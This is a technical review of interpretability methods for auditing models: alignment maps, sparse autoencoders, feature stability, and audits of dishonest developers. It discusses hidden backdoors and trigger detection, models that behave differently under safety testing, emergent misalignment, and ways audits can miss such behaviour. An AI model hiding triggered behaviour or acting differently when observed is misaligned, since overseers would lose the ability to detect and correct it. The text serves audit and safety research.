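| No lost information | Different inputs never give the same activations in any layer | With probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision |
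| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Probably in practice, though a very large vocabulary can break it |
| Enough room | The algorithm's nodes fit into the layers in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Yes, for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| Correct answers | The network performs the task when left alone | Yes, if the algorithm describes what the network does |

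The proof works layer by layer. Because the activations retain everything about the input, one can choose φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Suppose the base is input 17 and the source is input 42. Swapping the coordinate for B₁ gives 42 in that position and 17 everywhere else, a combination that no single input produces. This combination determines the algorithm's answer, which depends on the first pair of input 42 and the second pair of input 17. So one defines φ⁻¹ to send the combination to activations from which the network gives that answer. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Small changes to them leave the answer the same, so there are enough to give every combination its own activations and keep φ invertible.

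In effect, φ⁻¹ is an enormous lookup table that supplies the algorithm. The network provides only a record of the input and the ability to output "yes" and "no".

### Perfect matches in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity because a theorem about lookup tables doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a table. They started with the hierarchical equality task, using a perceptron with three layers of 16 neurons.

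When the maps were rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, and a researcher might conclude that the network represents B₁ and B₂ in its early layers and has merged them by the end. That conclusion depends on the choice of map, because accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were reversible networks. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained perceptron with random weights.

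For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and computes the answer from that, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map tried, the level expected from guessing. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so the maps tried were probably too small. Given only 1,000 training examples, a map could fit them almost perfectly, but given 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent even on those examples. The trained perceptron also places inputs with the same values of B₁ and B₂ close together. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 45 times closer than the closest inputs with different values, compared with about twice as close before the first layer. Individual objects can still be told apart there, but only with a very intricate map.

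Sutter and colleagues got more striking results on language models, using the two-name task from the GPT-2 studies. Their algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver in the second part of the sentence is the first or the second person introduced. They looked for this value in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using non-linear maps and assigning it half of a middle layer's coordinates.

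Accuracy was 100 per cent in models of every size with random weights. Such a model cannot predict who receives the gift, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. But a swap between different sentences still changes the activations, and the map controls where they end up. The algorithm could also be matched, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, even though they never learned the task.

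Training did change how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. We can therefore learn something about the network from how complex a map must be to succeed, even when a complex map's accuracy is uninformative.

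### The case for linear maps

The theorem refutes the unrestricted form of the method. It doesn't apply to rotations, which have far less freedom. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, too few to store the answers to a million swaps. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. The dilemma they describe arises when there is no such reason, because nobody has a principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

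Sutter and colleagues' best evidence for restricting the map comes from networks whose algorithm they knew. The task had three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched along with at least one of the others. One algorithm first checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and then whether either is true. The other first checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, and then whether both are true. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer, and another network to hold the other algorithm's values there. In that layer, rotations matched the right algorithm almost perfectly, but matched the wrong one only about 75 per cent of the time in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms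 almost equally well.

Another reason to expect linear encoding is that layers compute weighted sums, so they can easily use a value that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks.

There is limited evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions these "onions" along with circles, where the angle carries the information. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but the circle lies in a plane, so a rotation that isolates the plane can still swap one day for another. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes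 non-linearly, but most researchers have searched only with linear maps, which weakens this as evidence that none exist.

A search restricted to rotations can fail to match an algorithm to a network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for the carried digit in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry gave the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. The models may still have such a variable, because they might encode it non-linearly or in a layer that the search didn't select. But the failure shows that the restricted test is informative, unlike a test that every network passes.

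### Linear maps that connect unrelated features

Linear maps can still make a network appear to use a mechanism that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how, starting with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular if the subject of the sentence is a man and plural if the subject is a woman.

In a hypothetical language model, a direction n controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. A neuron g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Both nouns are singular, so (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman". The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) turns these into (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0), and converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender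 seems to control the verb, but only because the map links g to n.

Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already have many directions that separate inputs by some property. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can join any such direction to one that steers the output, provided the inputs in each group are tightly clustered and the groups are well separated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1B, maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the nonsensical gender rule appear to hold.

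Some parasite features look more plausible than that rule. One benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models use a variable for the carried 1 when they add two-digit numbers. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

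Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model can therefore add almost as well without these dimensions, even though editing them can change its answers. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the match is false.

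### Which maps count as evidence

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, ordinary objects implement practically any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of the same type, and they accept its conclusion. They hold that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and that if any map is allowed, every sufficiently large network that does a task implements every algorithm for it.

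They think this minimal notion is still useful, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining anything. An explanation is valuable when it predicts new cases. For example, if a child has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map is likely to help with such predictions only if it uses the encodings that the system uses. They suggest that the right restriction on maps may differ between kinds of system and task.

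This reply is right about explanation, but it gives too much weight to control. Controlling an untrained network through a map that contains the algorithm is much like typing in the answers. An auditor wants to know what a model will do without the map.

Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but maps for the other algorithms could be learned, and they worked on held-out examples. In the task with two names, the training and test data shared no sentences and accuracy on untrained models was still perfect, so these maps were not simple lookup tables of sentences.

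But the training and test sentences shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained one, non-linear maps remained perfect and rotations did reasonably well. So a demanding test of generalisation can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't, even with a flexible map. This result covers only one model and one layer, and success on new names wouldn't by itself show that a network had learned the task. A map trained on many more names might learn a general rule for reading them off an untrained network, and that rule would be in the map rather than the network.

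### What to report alongside a match

Suppose a model refuses more requests in safety tests than in ordinary use, and an auditor wants to know whether it responds to signs of testing or just to the length of the prompts. With a flexible enough map, both explanations could reach high interchange-intervention accuracy, and so could an implausible third. The accuracy figure means little unless the auditor also reports the class of map, its size and the number of coordinates swapped, because accuracy in the experiments rose with all three. The auditor should also report results for simpler maps.

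The auditor should then repeat the search on a network of the same design with random weights. If a map reaches 100 per cent on both networks, the match is no evidence about what training produced. If a rotation does well on the trained network and badly on the random one, a learned variable is a plausible explanation. The auditor should search as thoroughly on the random network as on the trained one. In one of the runs by Sutter and colleagues on an untrained model, the map stopped improving for about 2,000 training steps before its error suddenly fell. An auditor who stopped early would have recorded a failure, and could have taken it as evidence that the match on the trained network was meaningful.

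A random network is a poor check for parasite features, because the directions they exploit may exist only after training. An auditor can instead use the same class of map to search the trained model for an absurd rule, such as the one about gender and verbs. If the absurd rule fits as well as the serious one, the fit is not evidence for the serious one. The auditor can also delete the dimensions that the map found and compare the effect with that of deleting random ones.

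That comparison also needs a well-matched control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that turn broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. Removing a random subspace of the same size as the suspected one reduced misalignment by only 0.7 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the researchers drew the random subspace only once, and it captured much less of the model's activity than the suspected one. The result therefore can't show whether the suspected subspace matters for misalignment in particular or is just one that the model uses a lot. A fairer control would remove random directions that capture about as much of the model's activity as the suspected subspace.

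## Whether learned feature lists recover the network's own features

An auditor who searches for a variable with an alignment map has to guess the network's algorithm first. Without a basis for a guess, the auditor can instead train a second network to break a layer's activations down into a long list of features, and then read the list. Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs from such features. But activations can be divided up in many ways, and the list is good evidence about the model only if it matches the division the model uses.

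### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, each as a direction across many neurons. Only a few properties matter for any one piece of text, so the overlapping directions rarely interfere.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. From a layer's activations h it computes

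z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The code z has one entry per feature, and usually far more entries than h. The function σ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest (the TopK design). Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is mostly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength in z. Training minimises

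‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z),

where S(z) is a penalty for using many features or large strengths. TopK designs don't need the penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.

The transcoders used to build attribution graphs have the same form as autoencoders, but they approximate the perceptron layer's output, MLP(h), instead of the activations h, so that W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(h). Their features therefore describe what the layer does with the activations, whereas an autoencoder's features describe what the activations contain.

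Researchers or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor can then read twenty labels instead of thousands of numbers, or search the labels for words like "deception", as teams have done in audits of models with planted objectives.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Given a table of activations H with one column per input, the autoencoder is trained to find a dictionary of directions D and a sparse table of strengths Z such that H ≈ DZ. This problem is known as dictionary learning, and Barez and colleagues trace the method back to decades of work on it. A good fit does not determine D, because for any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR with strengths R⁻¹Z gives exactly the same product.

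A layer with two neurons could have d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) as the network's own features. Another feature list rotates both by about 37 degrees, to u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (−0.6, 0.8). Either pair can represent every activation exactly.

| Activations | Strengths of d₁ and d₂ | Strengths of u and v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 4 and −3 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 3 and 4 |

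Suppose the data are dense, meaning both features are active on every input, and suppose their strengths are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The activations then form a round cloud, and the strengths of u and v have exactly the same distribution as those of d₁ and d₂, so no amount of data could show which pair the network uses.

If the data are sparse, with only one feature active at a time, all the activations lie on two lines, as in the last two rows of the table. The network's own dictionary needs one active feature per input, while the rotated one needs two, so a penalty on the number of active features selects the network's own features.

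### Why some assumption is needed

Allowing curved encodings makes the ambiguity worse. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that if the data may be any non-linear function of some independent factors, infinitely many different sets of independent factors explain the data equally well. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as an object's position and size in a picture. They rescale each factor to follow a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud, and undo the rescaling. Each new factor mixes all the old ones, but the new factors are still independent and generate exactly the same data.

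These theorems show that recovering a network's own features requires some assumption about how the network encodes information. Sparse autoencoders assume that features add up linearly and that few are active at once, so the theorems don't rule them out. If a network doesn't encode its information this way, the autoencoder will still return a list of features, but there is no reason to expect them to be the network's own.

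Even when the dictionary is known, finding the best code with at most k active features is NP-hard. An autoencoder replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, which cannot always find the best code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different random seeds and measured what share of the features active in either code were active in both. The share was 49 per cent for a design that allows negative strengths, and 91 per cent when a slower search algorithm computed the codes from the same learned dictionaries. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, however, the slower algorithm's codes matched each other less across seeds than the autoencoders' codes did, so the simple encoder is probably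 not the main obstacle there.

A dictionary may also fail to determine the code. If it contains all four directions from the example, (1, 2) can be written as d₁ + 2d₂ or as 2u + v, and both use two active features. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. The theorem concerns a specially built dictionary, so it doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this problem.

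### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The four-direction dictionary fails because d₁ + 2d₂ − 2u − v = 0. In general, if two codes with at most k active features give the same activations, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero. The code is therefore unique if no combination of up to 2k directions cancels out. Proofs usually require the slightly stronger condition that no such combination comes close to cancelling.

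For the dictionary to be unique, the data must also be varied enough. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations exactly from M features, with at most K active at a time, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any dictionary whose directions don't nearly cancel needs at least K active features on some inputs to describe the activations exactly. One with M features that never uses more than K at a time must be the model's own dictionary, possibly reordered, and one with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active on some inputs.

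Other results relax or add conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features is identifiable even when their number is unknown, if the features are sparse and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only when the features are so sparse that almost every activation contains just one. Nelson and colleagues apply the condition about cancelling only to combinations of features that occur, which makes it measurable. If two autoencoders meet this condition and reconstruct accurately, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly match. While checking this proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it. They don't claim that the matching features are the network's true ones.

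Language models probably meet these conditions only in part. The dictionaries learned from them leave some reconstruction error, but the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires an exact fit. Many combinations of features never occur, such as Wimbledon without tennis. Some concepts are also not sparse. Weekdays, for example, lie on a circle, and nearly every day needs both coordinates of the circle's plane. As in the earlier dense case, the plane may be real, but the choice of two directions within it is arbitrary.

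### Different lists from different seeds

If an autoencoder found the network's own features, training it again from a different random starting point should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders so that their directions were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the same direction. By this test, two lists of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent, and two lists of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent.

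The unshared features were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other list contained no similar feature. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and matched features across runs by their similarity in the decoder alone. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features appeared in nearly every run, and 10 per cent in almost none. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable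 ones.

The directions of the unstable features also lay in very similar subspaces across runs, as expected if each run learned different axes within a shared plane. An artificial dictionary with some features confined to a plane produced the same pattern. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

Removing unstable features has little effect on average, but an audit that ignores them could miss a backdoor. Unstable features are active on about 0.18 per cent of words or word fragments, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, and they respond more often to particular strings of letters. A feature that detects a backdoor's trigger phrase might share these traits, and removing it would hardly change an average over ordinary text.

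In the GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the unstable share of features, but only to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether retraining would produce the same list. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features converge with more data, but the proof requires the best solution to be unique.

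Even similar dictionaries can represent the same input with different features. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the matched directions of two standard autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.81, but on a typical input, only about 40 per cent of the features active in either autoencoder were active in both.

Stability is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the network's own features. Older autoencoders that penalise the total strength of features are very stable on GPT-2, with only 0.3 per cent of features unstable in one setting, but they reconstruct the activations less well. These autoencoders might agree with one another because they share a bias. Comparing with an untrained network is more informative. On a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although automatic labelling could still give the features good scores.

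### Are the features basic units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) test a stronger claim, that some list is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further. They moved features from larger lists for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller lists were incomplete. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller list.

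Larger lists have a different problem, because the penalty on active features favors features that combine others. Suppose a model tracks the language and topic of a text, with four options for each. Eight features can describe this, with two active at a time. Sixteen combined features, such as "French law", can describe it with only one active per text, so a large autoencoder may learn those instead, even if the model handles language and topic separately.

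To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. When they gave a language model the parts of a feature and five candidate descriptions, it picked the right description 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein, and the rest may resemble "scientist" only because networks give related concepts similar directions.

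Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for why some learned features are stable and others are not. They prove that, under their assumptions, a list that is too short still recovers the features most common in its training data, and that longer lists add rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, about 70 per cent of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger lists, the largest of which had 131,000 features. Lists trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features split into narrower ones in medium-sized lists and then reappeared in the largest, as the theory predicts.

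This is good evidence that common features are more than accidents of training, at least in these two models. But auditors often care about rare features, which, according to the theory, appear last. Training the autoencoder on text where the suspected behaviour is common should therefore help, if the auditor knows what that text looks like.

### Small changes to a prompt

An auditor who reads a prompt's most active features also assumes that a trivial rewording wouldn't change them much. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on five language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word in each that has several meanings, and recorded the activations at that word as the sentence was paraphrased. The mildest paraphrases replaced one earlier word with a synonym. For the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence.

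For each sentence and layer, they drew the smallest box that contained the activations from all paraphrases of a given strength. They searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. For the worst layer, the table gives the overlap between the two sets, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in either.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewrite | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewrite |
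|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.05 means about 2. But these are the worst points the search found, and there may be no real sentence that produces them, because the box allows any mixture of coordinates from different paraphrases across the 768 coordinates of GPT-2's activations.

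The same caution applies to the most striking example, a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Ladner and Althoff considered swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", and their search found a point in the resulting box where all four biological features were no longer in the top eight. They don't show that the reworded sentence itself has this effect.

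Their main contribution is a guarantee that covers the whole box. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model if, for every point h in the box, no coordinate of h − SAE(h) exceeds δ in absolute value. For a transcoder, the difference is MLP(h) − TC(h). A verifier like the one Hadad and colleagues used for circuits proves an upper bound on the smallest possible δ, and a search for bad points gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch with the model there is real and not just a weakness of the verifier.

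Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified bound by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, though the reconstruction of the original sentences got slightly worse.

The bound was still large. Its median was around 50 in tests of this method, although the mild paraphrases typically moved each coordinate by less than 1 either way. The benefit also depends on the size of the box. For very small changes, the original autoencoder has the better guarantee. With a tiny box of fixed size, its median bound was 11, compared with about 30 for the retrained autoencoder.

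The training also did not make the list of active features much more secure. Only two or three of the original top 20 were certain to stay there throughout the box. A feature counts as certain if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible strength. This test assumes that all the other features can reach their maximum strength at once, which may be impossible, so the true number could be higher.

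Much of the change may come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21 per cent of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful list of features should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute the low number of retained features partly to the model's fragility. Testing real paraphrases that leave the model's predictions unchanged could separate the two causes.

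A small δ would not show that the features are the network's own, either. The rotated dictionary in the two-neuron example reconstructs every activation perfectly, so its δ is zero.

### Features that the list leaves out

As with circuits, the measured effect of suppressing a feature remains valid even if another autoencoder would have learned a different set of features. The feature's label is less certain, so the auditor should check it on new prompts.

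A search that finds no feature for deception is much weaker evidence, because another random seed might have produced one. Searching the lists from several autoencoders helps, but Paulo and Belrose found that after nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical list still appeared in no other list. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and kept the ones that recurred most, which gave a more stable list with nearly the same reconstruction quality. This is sensible for describing a model's usual behaviour, but an auditor looking for something rare should also keep the features that recurred less.

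## Auditing a developer who may be dishonest

A developer who wants to pass an audit can deceive the auditor as well as rely on the network's complexity. For example, a company that screens job applications can attach to every rejection a fair-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how its model decides. If the auditor sees only decisions and explanations, the question is whether enough of them can expose the lie. An auditor who has the weights worries instead that someone has hidden a behaviour in the model that only a secret trigger sets off.

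### Comparing explanations with decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor with black-box access who collects the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people and checks whether they are consistent.

Suppose the company tells a rejected applicant that its model rejects everybody who has no degree and less than two years' experience. This explanation consists of a region R, containing everyone with those two properties, and a simple rule g for the decisions inside it, here "always reject". If the auditor's sample contains 50 other people in the region and the model accepted 15 of them, the rule is wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this error rate the local loss:

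L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R ],

where x is the applicant, f is the model and x′ is a random member of the population. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10 per cent, and estimates what share of applicants received an explanation whose local loss is at least that high.

Consistency is only a minimum requirement. An explanation can match every decision in its region and still mislead, for instance by citing a harmless feature that usually accompanies the one the model uses.

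Several popular methods fit this format. Anchors gives a box of inputs that mostly receive the same decision, and gradients and LIME can be read as linear rules for a small region. SHAP scores specify neither a region nor a rule, so the auditor can't check them this way. They also carry no guaranteed information about local behaviour.

### Why small regions make checking expensive

The auditor can test an explanation only on other people who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality λ as the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. In a sample of 10,000 people, about ten will fall in a region of that size if λ is one in a thousand, but if λ is one in a billion, there will almost certainly be nobody there besides the applicant, and the auditor could not detect a false explanation.

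One way to audit is to split the sample, take some explanations from one part and measure their local losses on the other. Up to logarithmic factors, this works with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₂ is the error the auditor accepts in the estimated share and ε₁ is the relative error accepted in the threshold γ.

The lower bound applies to every possible method of auditing and to almost any population with a continuous feature. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For some model and some explanations with locality λ, the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if the sample is no larger than

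1 / (2592 × ε × λ^(1 − 8ε)).

An auditor cannot do better by combining weak clues from many regions with only a few people in each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing two families of models that differ in how many of their explanations are bad, but look identical to anyone who sees only a few people per region. With both tolerances at 1 per cent, an auditor who saw 23 people in every region would learn nothing about which family the model came from.

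The difficulty of the audit therefore depends on how small the regions are. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. The table uses that share in the lower bound, with tolerances of 1 per cent, but only as an illustration, because the lower bound was proved for boxes and constant rules.

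| Features | Largest share a region can cover | Sample size at which an audit can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 340 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8 million |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 200 billion |
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁴⁷ | about 10⁴² |

These figures show how fast the required number of people grows, but they are a poor guide to the number itself. For ten features and γ = 10 per cent, the formula for the method that works gives about 20 billion people, but the true requirement could be as low as 340. For images, which have thousands of features, the gap hardly matters.

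The result also assumes that the auditor cannot choose which applicants to test. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can place them inside the region, so its size no longer matters. By a standard inequality, 185 random draws from a region are enough to estimate a rule's accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of features. But the draws have to resemble real cases, which is feasible for a form with ten fields but harder for photographs, because random points near a photograph are mostly noise.

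### When explanations save queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) lets the auditor choose the inputs and assumes that the developer answers truthfully. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, ever changes the decision.

How much an explanation helps depends on its type. For a linear model, the auditor needs one query if the developer returns the nearest input with the opposite decision. The shortest way across a flat boundary is at right angles to it, so the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights. If the postcode is the same in both, its weight is zero. Anchors may not help at all in the worst case, because an accurate anchor can be a box that lies entirely on the side of the input facing away from the boundary. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path to the decision, the worst-case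 number of queries grows with the number of nodes.

Averages on real data were much lower.

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

For linear models, ordinary anchors also cut the number of queries, by more than half on the income data.

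The worst-case counts are clearly too pessimistic for an auditor looking for a dependence that exists. All the trees in this experiment used the feature in question, so the auditor could stop on finding it. But to show that a tree never uses a feature, the auditor would have to see every branch, which is the worst case.

The low averages also depend on the developer's honesty. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the developer answers every query using a model other than the one being audited, the auditor cannot tell. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them by sampling, but for anchors this takes more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing the feature directly.

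### Answers prepared for the auditor

A developer who recognises the auditor's queries can change the answers to them without building a second model. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few answers the developer needs to change. Suppose an auditor submits 400 cases, half from each of two groups, to compare the groups' acceptance rates. The developer can hide one percentage point of the difference by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the right answers to 20 of the cases, and the developer can't tell which, the chance of catching the change is about 10 per cent.

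Godinot and colleagues propose that the developer answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor then uses a cryptographic lookup to read only some of the answers, without revealing which. To hide the same difference, the developer has to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

Cryptography can also stop a developer from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each explanation comes with a proof that the developer ran LIME correctly on the committed model. For small networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. However, the proof doesn't make LIME's explanation more faithful, and a developer can still commit to a model with a hidden behaviour.

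For simple statistics such as accuracy, the developer can do most of the scoring without being trusted. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that to verify an average to within a margin g, an auditor needs to evaluate only about 1/g outputs instead of 1/g². With a margin of 1 per cent and ignoring constants, the auditor picks 10,000 inputs, the developer reports a score for each, and the auditor rescores a random 100. But a behaviour that appears on one input in a million changes the average by only about a millionth, which is too little for such a check to detect.

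### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer who directly controls a model can hide such a rare behaviour from every efficient test. For some kinds of model, this holds even when the auditor has the weights.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, the defender looks at one input and decides whether it is the trigger. They define success through a game:

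1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

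The defender has white-box access, meaning a full description of the function. The trigger must be random. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could give f an odd exception at x* and f* one somewhere else, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε, and is never below one half. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to recognise, because a function from a limited class must take an unusual form to make an exception for very few inputs.

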